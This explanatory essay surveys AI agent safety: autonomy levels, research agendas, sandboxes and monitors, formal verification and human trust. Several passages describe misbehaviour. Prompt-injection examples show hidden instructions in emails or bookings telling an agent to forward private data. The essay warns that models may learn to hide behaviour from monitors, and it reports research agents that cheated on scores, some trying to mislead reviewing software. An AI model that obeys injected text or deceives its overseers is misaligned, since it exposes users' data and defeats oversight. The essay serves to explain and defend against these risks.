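# Safe AI agents: human trust, human-agent interaction and the limits of technical safety

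## What AI agents are and what it means for one to be safe

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with little or no human instruction on each step. Most agents now in use rely on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Unlike a chatbot that uses the same model only to answer questions, an agent can also run code, fill in forms, send messages or spend money.

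The word "agent" is much older than these systems. Computer scientists have long applied it to anything that perceives an environment and acts on it, including chess programs. *AI Agent Governance*, an April 2025 field guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), traces the current wave to 2023, when open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI wrapped software around language models so that they could work as agents. In January 2025 OpenAI previewed Operator, an agent that uses a computer, and soon afterwards Anthropic previewed Claude Code, which writes software. Deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025, but doubts about reliability and security were holding back further adoption, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors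 from 13 countries.

Definitions differ mainly over how much independence makes a system an agent. The Singapore contributors reserve the term for systems that plan and act with little to no human oversight. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, instead describes degrees of "agenticness", which rise with the difficulty of the goal, the complexity of the setting, the system's ability to adapt to surprises and the extent to which it works without intervention. Under the Singapore contributors' definition, a system would stop being an agent if people supervised it closely enough. The looser usage, which treats supervision as something people can adjust, fits current products better.

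### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) describes an employee asking an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, assign a category and submit the claim through the company's expense system. It carries out each step and reads the result before moving to the next. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the model has to produce its next step from a record that includes the rejection but not the cap or any other rule that might apply. It might ask the employee whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the employee agrees, the agent reads the policy, revises the plan and continues until it finishes the task or needs another answer.

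No programmer wrote that detour in advance. The language model determines each step during the run, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can take different paths (*Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, 2026). A passed test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave later than it would be for conventional software.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and limits under which the model operates. For an agent that files expenses, the harness might require it to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, or forbid it to submit a claim without confirmation. Tools are the services the agent can use, such as email, a calendar or the expense system. Without them, it could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. An agent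 on a laptop inside a company network has different data available, and can do different damage, than the same agent on a private phone. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of the limited text the model can take in at one time and an outside database that keeps information between sessions.

A fault in any of these parts can undo good work in the others. A well-trained model can still be misused through an overly permissive tool, and Anthropic concludes that safeguards have to cover all four parts. That seems right, but it is also convenient for a model developer, since customers choose many of the tools and much of the environment.

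### Why acting changes the safety problem

A person who receives a false statement from a chatbot can usually check it before acting on it. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, in their September 2026 survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, observe that an agent with access to a financial account or a clinical workflow may turn the same model error into an action that is difficult to reverse. They propose matching safeguards to the likely consequences of failure. Their critical tier, where harm is irreversible, covers health care, critical infrastructure and legal systems. The next tier, where harm is significant but recoverable, covers code deployment, personnel decisions and the management of financial accounts. Scheduling and research assistance are in the third tier, and work that a person can easily verify is in the lowest. The boundaries are debatable. Whether a mistaken bank transfer can be recovered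 may depend on who received it, which suggests that reversibility is a property of the individual action more than of the sector.

Errors also carry over from step to step. If an agent got each step right with probability *p*, and the steps were independent, it would complete *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, the probability for 50 steps is about 60 per cent. Actual success rates can be higher, because an agent that observes its results can notice a mistake and repair it. They can also be lower, because a fact that the model has invented can lead to a wrong tool call, and the output of that call then feeds into every later step. A supervisor also cannot judge a step without knowing what came before it. An email to an outside address is routine after the agent has fetched public market data, but may be a leak after it has queried client records.

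Finally, an agent's actions create risks for people who never chose to use it, such as recipients of its messages, sellers who take its orders and colleagues whose files it edits. Strangers can also attack the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material it will read, for example an email with an instruction to forward the last ten messages in the inbox. People check an agent far less often than it acts, so a mistake or an attack may continue through many steps before anyone looks.

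### Four meanings of "safe"

Writers on agents use the word "safe" for at least four properties, and it is common to slide from one to another.

One sense of safety is that the agent does what its user means. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats this as the core problem of agent security because users cannot list in advance every permission an open-ended task will require, and fixed rules cannot settle many cases. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project directory depends on how the user has organised the project. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old".

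A safe agent also stays within its authority. *MobileGrail* (2026) illustrates this with two cases involving agents that operate a phone. In the first, a user wants the address of a hotel added to a calendar event, and the agent takes the address from the booking confirmation. This is within its authority because it only fills in a detail missing from the request. In the second, the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the user's itinerary to an outside address. Following it would disclose information the user never agreed to share. Broad delegation also has limits. Under *MobileGrail*'s rules, an instruction to do whatever Ella says does not by itself authorize a transfer to Ella's account.

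In a workplace, an agent's authority comes mainly from sources other than its user. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) derives an agent's legitimate purpose from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. It does not treat the user's request as a trusted source, because the request may be mistaken, out of scope or malicious. A bank's agent may therefore be staying within its authority by refusing to do what a clerk wants.

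A safe agent also does not harm others, no matter who gives the order. Finally, people can stop and correct it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown from those entitled to impose them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an outside layer of software that can revoke an agent's permissions provides something similar at the level of the whole system. However, researchers working on authorization assume that the agent will respect a correctly placed barrier, while AI safety researchers have to consider agents that reason about the barrier and comply only when someone is watching. Neither group has yet stated what it can rely on the other to provide.

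An agent can do what its user means, stay within what the user authorised and have a working stop button, and still be unsafe. In an example from *MobileGrail*, a user tells an agent to send a sexually harassing text message and specifies the wording and the recipient. An agent that sends it follows the user's instructions but harms the recipient, and *MobileGrail*'s policy classes the act as unsafe regardless of the user's wishes.

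Test results also show this separation. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) reports unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 per cent of tasks where the user's request seemed harmless, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of the lowest rates of unsafe behaviour when the user's intent was malicious, but the highest, 85.7 per cent, when it was benign. A model that had learned to refuse bad requests could still do damage while carrying out good ones, by misunderstanding the goal or missing a danger hidden in the context. A good refusal score is therefore not enough to show that an agent is safe. These figures come from a safety benchmark of 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong in daily use now.

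### Developer, deployer and user: the cheesecake example

Shavit and colleagues illustrate the problem of responsibility with an invented case. A user outside Japan asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Such an agent has a developer, a deployer and a user. The developer builds it, mainly by training the model that determines its capabilities and general behaviour. The deployer puts it into service by choosing the instructions, connecting the tools and providing the interface. The user gives it a task. One company may fill two of these roles, and several companies may share one. In the white paper's example, a scheduling assistant runs on OpenAI's model and infrastructure while another firm supplies the application, so OpenAI is the developer and both firms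 are deployers. The division of responsibility also depends on the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more of the responsibility than a consumer using a diagnostic app at home, where more of it would fall on the app's maker.

According to Shavit and colleagues, the developer, the deployer, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase. The developer could have made the model more reliable in following its user's goals. The deployer could have barred it from acting without explicit approval. The user could have declined to let a system make purchases when it was commonly known not to be fully reliable. The airline could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket. Each can therefore blame the others, and in the worst case the loss falls on a party that had no reasonable way to avoid it.

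These remedies differ in how much effort they take and in who has the knowledge to apply them. An approval step before payment, which the deployer controls, would have caught the ticket with one click from the user. But requiring approval for the flour, the eggs and the cream cheese too would remove most of the convenience for which the user delegated the shopping, and a user who has confirmed six grocery orders may confirm the seventh without reading it. A better model would spare everyone the clicks, but no developer can foresee every misreading. Only the user knows that no trip is planned, but the user cannot inspect the model, and the airline sees a valid order.

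The agent was unsafe in at least one of the four senses, because it did not do what its user meant. Whether it also exceeded its authority depends on how the user worded the permission to buy. No third party came to harm. Even a perfectly working off-switch would have been useless, because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

The white paper proposed seven practices that could become a shared baseline for all three parties: checking that the agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, setting sensible default behaviour, keeping its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable, and preserving the ability to interrupt it. A court or an insurer could then ask who had departed from that baseline. Shavit and colleagues also held that at least one person or legal entity should answer for every uncompensated direct harm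 an agent causes, though they made no strong recommendation about how to divide that responsibility. At the time, they said, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-4, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

### Levels of autonomy

How much the user could have done about the plane ticket depends on the role the agent leaves them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out five levels of autonomy based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. The paper illustrates every level with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

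| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries or code while the user does the research | Plans the work and directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user | Edits the plan and the text, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
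| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, and approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and delivers the finished report | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off-switch |

An agent at level 4 would probably have asked before it paid for the flight, if someone had classed buying a ticket as a consequential action. At level 5, the user would have had the log and the off-switch. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think level 5 could be justified if the material is so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse, or if the agent runs in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

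Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision, which gives it high autonomy but very little agency. By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become available as systems grow more capable. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these autonomy scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. It adopts the five user roles to decide how strict an organisation's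 controls should be.

The design view is persuasive up to a point, but it is harder to apply than the table suggests. Anthropic lets users set permissions for each action, so the same assistant may read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. The level of autonomy then depends on the action, and one agent can operate at several levels. Autonomy is also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first with no help and then with increasing help until it passes a set threshold. This finds the least help the agent needs to succeed, which is close to measuring its capability, although they wanted to keep capability separate from autonomy.

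### How research agendas divide the work

Three recent publications set out what researchers should do to make agents safe, and they divide the work differently. *AI Agent Governance*, a guide from IAPS, sorts proposals into five categories by the result they are meant to achieve. Alignment measures bring an agent's behaviour into line with the values and intentions of whoever it acts for. Control measures keep it within set limits, for instance through shutdown mechanisms or tools that roll back its actions. Visibility measures, such as identity numbers for agents and activity logs, allow people to observe it, and security measures protect it from attack. Societal integration covers liability rules, fair access and other arrangements outside the system. IAPS found the field at an early stage, with few researchers and many proposals that existed only on paper. In the tests that the guide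 cites, the agents of the time completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks that take a person an hour or more.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's report is organised by the stages of a system's life instead: assessing its risks, developing it, controlling it in operation and preparing society for failures. The contributors gave this last area its own heading in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention does not stop every failure. Although their agenda is technical and excludes research on AI policy, they state that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles: least privilege (giving an agent no more access than its task requires), traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience,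 multi-agent stability, runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. It finds that no single actor can ensure all of these, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

Syed and colleagues organise their survey around five dimensions of trust: safety and robustness, alignment and human oversight, transparency and auditability, privacy, and regulatory compliance. They use the phrase "capability-trust gap" to describe an imbalance in testing. Well-known benchmarks measure whether an agent can repair a software fault or navigate a website, but they do not by themselves measure whether it withstands an attack, keeps to its goal over a long run or works in a way that people can follow. This lack of evidence does not establish that capable agents are untrustworthy. To address the gap, they propose a six-phase development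 process with checks at each phase, but acknowledge that it has not yet been tested empirically.

The three agendas agree on much, including alignment, security and the need for records. They differ on where human supervision and the law belong. None of the five categories in the IAPS guide is about the supervisor's attention or skill. The Singapore companion report makes human oversight a separate principle. Syed and colleagues group it with alignment, although an agent can be well aligned but badly supervised, or the reverse. The IAPS guide places law under societal integration, the main Singapore report does not cover it, and Syed and colleagues treat it as a matter of compliance.

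These choices reflect a disagreement about where an agent's safety must come from. Some researchers hold that developers should build it into the agent through training and technical safeguards. Others hold that it depends on justified human trust, meaning that people rely on an agent only as far as its competence and alignment warrant. Others look to governance: the laws, standards, contracts, audits and organisational rules that determine who may do what with an agent and who is accountable for harm. Still others hold that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. The dispute depends on five questions: whether people can supervise agents effectively, whether they can see what an agent is doing and why, whether technical safeguards hold in real use, whether agents that behave well alone are safe together, and whether laws, standards and audits can make agents safer.

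## The view that safety should be built into the agent

People who hold the technical view want an agent to be safe the way a bridge is safe, because of how engineers built it and regardless of who crosses it. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) credits a deeper understanding of civil engineering with bringing the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Building codes and inspectors presumably helped, but they could only require what engineers had learned to build. Users of agents get tired and laws lag behind, so on this view developers should supply protection that doesn't depend on alert users or up-to-date laws.

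Google DeepMind has published one of the fullest versions of this view, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). The paper covers future systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but most of the safeguards also suit present agents. It focuses on misuse, where a user instructs the system to cause harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues recommend that developers first train the model not to pursue the wrong aims. In case that training fails, they recommend that developers also treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and restricting what it can access.

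The plane ticket in the cheesecake example fits neither category. Shah and colleagues would call it a mistake, because the agent did not know it was causing harm. They recommend guarding against mistakes by using more capable models, releasing them gradually, using software to verify each action before the agent carries it out, and keeping agents away from situations with extreme stakes.

### Safeguards from training to release

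In preference training, people judge a model's outputs, and developers use the judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate any output. Developers then adjust the original model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The aim is to make harmful behaviour rarer, but Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the method works only if raters can recognise good performance and the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. In a variant, another AI system does some or all of the rating, guided by a written set of principles known as a constitution. This gives developers far more feedback than people could supply.

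The principles also cover when an agent should stop. Anthropic trains its model Claude in ambiguous scenarios and rewards it for pausing to ask instead of assuming. In use, Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks. The training should produce this pattern, but the figures do not measure whether Claude paused at the right moments.

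Limits on tools and data hold even when the training has failed. An administrator gives the harness a list of what the agent may read, change or call, and the harness blocks everything else. An agent without a payment tool cannot buy a plane ticket, even if it misreads the request. The same limits restrict what an attacker gains by hijacking the agent. Shah and colleagues would also limit who can use a model, reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted users. Every restriction makes the agent less useful, because blocking a tool to prevent misuse also prevents its legitimate use.

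A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which the agent runs its code. The user or administrator specifies which folders and servers the agent may reach, and the operating system enforces those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and servers. If the agent could connect to any server, an attacker who had taken it over could send out the user's private keys. If the agent could reach any file, it could break out of the sandbox and gain network access. Sandboxing also spares users many approval prompts. It limits damage more than it prevents it. Anthropic warns that an agent with any outside connection can still leak the data it can read, and that an agent with permission to edit a project can still damage that project.

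Automated monitors check requests and proposed actions while the agent works, often using some of the preceding record, and estimate how likely each is to cause harm. The system can then block the action, refer it to a person or restrict the user's access. Monitors are meant to catch hostile users, hijacked agents and misaligned models. Shah and colleagues warn that if a monitor's output is used to train the model it monitors, the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

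Developers evaluate the whole system before release. Shah and colleagues first test whether the model could cause severe harm without safeguards. If it could not, the developer can argue for release on the basis of that inability. If it could, a team of testers attacks the protected system. The testers may receive full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make. These attacks measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how to convert that difficulty into an overall level of risk. The developer sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

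### How much protection layers add

Developers combine these safeguards because none of them catches everything. Engineers call this defence-in-depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes AI developers adopting it to limit the damage when one safeguard fails.

In a hypothetical case, an agent attempts 1,000 bad actions, and three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of them. If the safeguards fail independently, the first lets through 100 actions, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through one, or 0.1 per cent of the original total. But if all three miss the same 100 actions, perhaps because those actions look like ordinary work, the second and third safeguards add no protection and 10 per cent still get through.

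Real safeguards probably lie somewhere in between. If each safeguard still misses 10 per cent of the 1,000 actions, but 20 actions get past all of them and failures on the rest are independent, the three together miss just over 2 per cent. This is about twenty times the figure for full independence, and a fourth safeguard that missed the same 20 actions would barely reduce it.

The overlap between safeguards' weaknesses therefore matters as much as the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human preferences, training on AI preferences and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model shared almost all of their weaknesses. All three could fail if judging an answer is no easier than producing one, or if a model pretends to be aligned during training. They conclude that researchers should often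 favour a technique that fails under different conditions over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory.

They left aside monitoring and other outside controls, where independence may be easier to find. An operating system blocks a forbidden connection without interpreting the text that led the agent to attempt it, whereas a monitor built on a similar language model has to interpret that text and may misjudge it as the agent did.

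### Anthropic's five principles

The developer Anthropic, for example, set out this view in August 2025 in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. The framework's five principles are human control, transparency, alignment with people's values and expectations, privacy, and security.

Under the principle of human control, an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions should get approval before it cancels any. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can by default read the files in its directory without asking but needs permission to change code or systems. Transparency means people can follow the agent's reasoning. A manager who asks an agent to reduce the loss of customers may be baffled when it contacts the facilities team about office layouts, unless it explains that customers leave more often when their sales representatives sit in a noisy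 open-plan area.

The alignment principle addresses agents that do more than anyone wanted. For example, an agent told to organise some files might delete apparent duplicates and rebuild the whole folder structure. The privacy principle covers information that an agent carries from one task to another, such as a confidential decision in one department that it mentions while helping another. For security, Anthropic uses classifiers to detect prompt injection and reviews the tools it lists in its directory.

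Anthropic says the framework is early and leaves some problems unsolved, including how much detail an agent should show. People can't judge whether the agent is on track if they see too little, and they are overwhelmed if they see too much. The framework also sets no measurable thresholds, so an outsider could not use it to decide whether a particular agent meets its standards. Human control and transparency only protect people if someone pays attention, so the framework is less purely technical than the view it represents.

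### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger assurance than tests can give. They point out that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Testing cannot rule out failures that the testers missed.

Their alternative, Guaranteed Safe AI, is a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification. It produces either a proof that the system complies or an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and outsiders can audit the result. The system's outputs take effect only if they pass the verifier's check, so the system can remain a black box.

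One example is an agent that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory synthesises them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification forbids sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen. For each sequence, the agent has to verify whether the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is right about everything relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a course of action that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For an illustrative *ε* of 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. The actual probability may be much higher, but the proof cannot establish this.

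The specification also has to capture what people care about. A rule that a shopping assistant may spend no more than 50 dollars without confirmation, which would have prevented the plane ticket purchase, is easier to formalise than a rule that it may buy only what its user wants. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a substitute that works in ordinary cases may fail once a capable system optimises for it. Even a correct proof about software assumes that the hardware works as expected, and attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

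Critics may object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which theirs at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an agent's ability to predict people does not give its supervisors a model they can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest verifying that the system is safe across a range of possible human behaviour, which would avoid the need for exact predictions but would probably forbid many harmless actions.

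The proposal is most convincing for narrow jobs with clear rules, such as translating a program into another programming language without changing what it does, or building chips that work only in permitted locations. An office assistant that reads email and negotiates with strangers is close to the hardest case.

### Why put technical work first?

One argument for this view is that agents can act faster than people can respond. An agent can send a hundred emails before its user has read one, and a regulator may hear of the damage months later. Shah and colleagues are also concerned about the pace of development. They find it plausible that very capable systems will exist by 2030 and that automated research will then accelerate progress, leaving little time to notice and react to new problems. They therefore prefer safeguards that developers can add quickly to existing training methods.

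The argument is strongest for safeguards that already exist, because inventing new ones takes time too. Shah and colleagues assume capabilities will grow without large jumps, so developers can test each safeguard before they depend on it. Institutions can also act in advance, since a liability rule is already in force when the agent makes its first mistake and may have changed how the developer built the agent.

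Built-in safeguards, such as resistance to hidden instructions, also work in every country, whatever the local law. Scientists from different countries can work on these safeguards together without first agreeing on legislation, as they did at the May 2026 meeting in Singapore that produced the research priorities published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs could help governments cooperate too, because each government could check another's systems without having to trust it, much as inspection made some nuclear treaties possible.

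But a safeguard built into a model stays there only if nobody removes it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the protections in place, whereas someone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists designing models that withstand such modification as an unsolved problem.

Reuel and colleagues focus on a different argument for technical work, that nobody can obey or enforce a rule without the means to do so. Policymakers embraced watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, when it was unclear whether the available methods were good enough. A law may require independent audits, but auditors need enough access to examine the model and a way to verify what the developer tells them. Reuel and colleagues argue that technical work can show where rules are needed, help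 officials choose between them and provide the tools for enforcement.

This shows that governance needs engineers, but not that safeguards inside the agent should come first, because a tool that verifies a chip's location or a model's training data does not make the model behave better. Reuel and colleagues exclude technical work aimed directly at safety from their field unless it also supports governance. They warn against relying on technical fixes alone for social problems, and say that solving every problem on their list would still not solve AI governance.

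### Can agents speed up the work?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026, suggests that agents could speed up some of the technical progress this view depends on. The study had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to retrain small open models with known faults. The ten faults included deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying hidden instructions.

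Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After monitoring software approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on. The agents continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

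The score measured how much of the available improvement a method achieved. A method that raised a model from 60 to 90 per cent on a test, for example, would score three quarters. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores from three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability, and kept one more test hidden from the agents.

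For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods, and their proposals covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent.

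Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it benefits from luck. A smaller trial was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of its behaviour, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

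These results are self-reported. The work came from Anthropic's own fellowship programme, and Claude models served as the researcher and the monitor, and as the judge in the main behavioural audits. The check on general ability was also too coarse to distinguish a drop of about 10 points from chance. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten main runs, by about that much in five of them.

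Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewing software about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The study is encouraging about faults that researchers already know how to measure, but the agents cannot work on a fault that nobody has written a test for.

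### What holders of the view concede

Few of these researchers claim that technical work is enough. Shah and colleagues call it "only half of the picture" and want common standards to keep competition from eroding safety. They do not address harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, because these often call for new norms or institutions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that technical solutions will not suffice unless developers everywhere adopt them. They also think society should decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation. Some critics go further and dispute that safety is a property of a model at all.

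Cost is another difficulty. Dung and Mai found that the designs with the fewest weaknesses would probably be the least competitive, and they expect private companies to avoid them for fear of falling behind. They propose public funding and political action, so the most promising technical options may depend on governance. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful because the expense of developing specifications and verification methods could be spread over many later systems.

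Supporters of this view also concede that current safeguards are unreliable. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that current measures do not reliably prevent harm and that evidence of how they perform in real conditions is limited. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find before release.

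Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 framework that it does not yet have a reliable way to measure whether an agent's values match those of the people it serves. Until it does, the company says, human control and transparency will be particularly important.

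## The view that safety depends on justified human trust

Researchers who study how people work with machines think an agent's safety depends partly on who is using it. They would want a capable supervisor even if developers could measure the agent's values. For example, a company's expense agent might misread foreign receipts. An employee who knows this checks those receipts and leaves the rest, while one who never checks submits incorrect claims, even though both use the same model, harness and tools.

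Older kinds of automation provide the evidence for this view. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse when they reject what it can do.

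These cases show that people can turn a correctable fault into an accident by expecting too much of a machine. They do not show that engineering matters less than trust, since a better navigation system would also have prevented the grounding of the Royal Majesty.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the trusting person, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so a user who connects a bank account to a shopping agent needs far more trust than one who gives it a prepaid card with 20 dollars on it.

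Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability. A manager who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, but employees do not trust him with bad news. They also distinguish trust from cooperation, because an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts if she knows that a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. This second distinction matters for AI agents because many technical safeguards work like the powerful manager, letting people use an agent without having to trust it very far.

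Lee and See adapted the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or an automated system, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Defining trust as an attitude separates it from behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit.

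Three terms follow from these definitions, and the expense agent can illustrate each.

- Trust is an attitude of the user. An employee who feels comfortable letting the agent submit her claims unread trusts it, even if she has not yet done so.
- Trustworthiness is a property of the agent. An agent that would file every claim correctly is trustworthy for that task, even if nobody in the office will touch it.
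- Reliance is what the user does. An employee with a deadline in ten minutes may submit the agent's claims unread although she suspects that they contain mistakes. She relies on the agent without trusting it.

Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all. *Keep Trusting*, which defends the idea of trustworthy AI, quotes Thomas Metzinger calling it "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. Metzinger served on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis likewise argue that it is misplaced to talk of trusting such assistants. On this view, people can rely on software but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill and makes no promises.

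Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, accept that AI systems lack motives and commitments. They reply to the objection that people can therefore only rely on these systems, not trust them. Mere reliance, they argue, presupposes regular, predictable behaviour, which these systems often do not show, and people experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know they are dealing with a machine. People can also trust the developers, who do have motives. The objection is a useful warning against treating a friendly tone as evidence of goodwill, but it does little to settle when someone should let an agent act unchecked. That question arises whether we call the relationship trust or reliance.

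### What makes trust justified

This view needs an account of when trust is deserved, because if any trust counted, developers could improve safety with better marketing. Jonker and Tielman note that research on AI has no single definition of appropriate trust.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "contract" for what a person trusts a system to do. A contract may be a written promise or an unstated expectation, for example that a system will predict correctly or will not discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. Suppose a user trusts a system because its interface looks expensive. That trust is unwarranted even if a well-funded developer has produced both a polished interface and an accurate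 model, because the model's accuracy did not cause the trust.

This definition suggests an experiment. A researcher measures how much users trust a system, secretly makes the system worse or better, then measures their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. If users trust a sabotaged agent as much as before, something other than its performance must be sustaining their trust.

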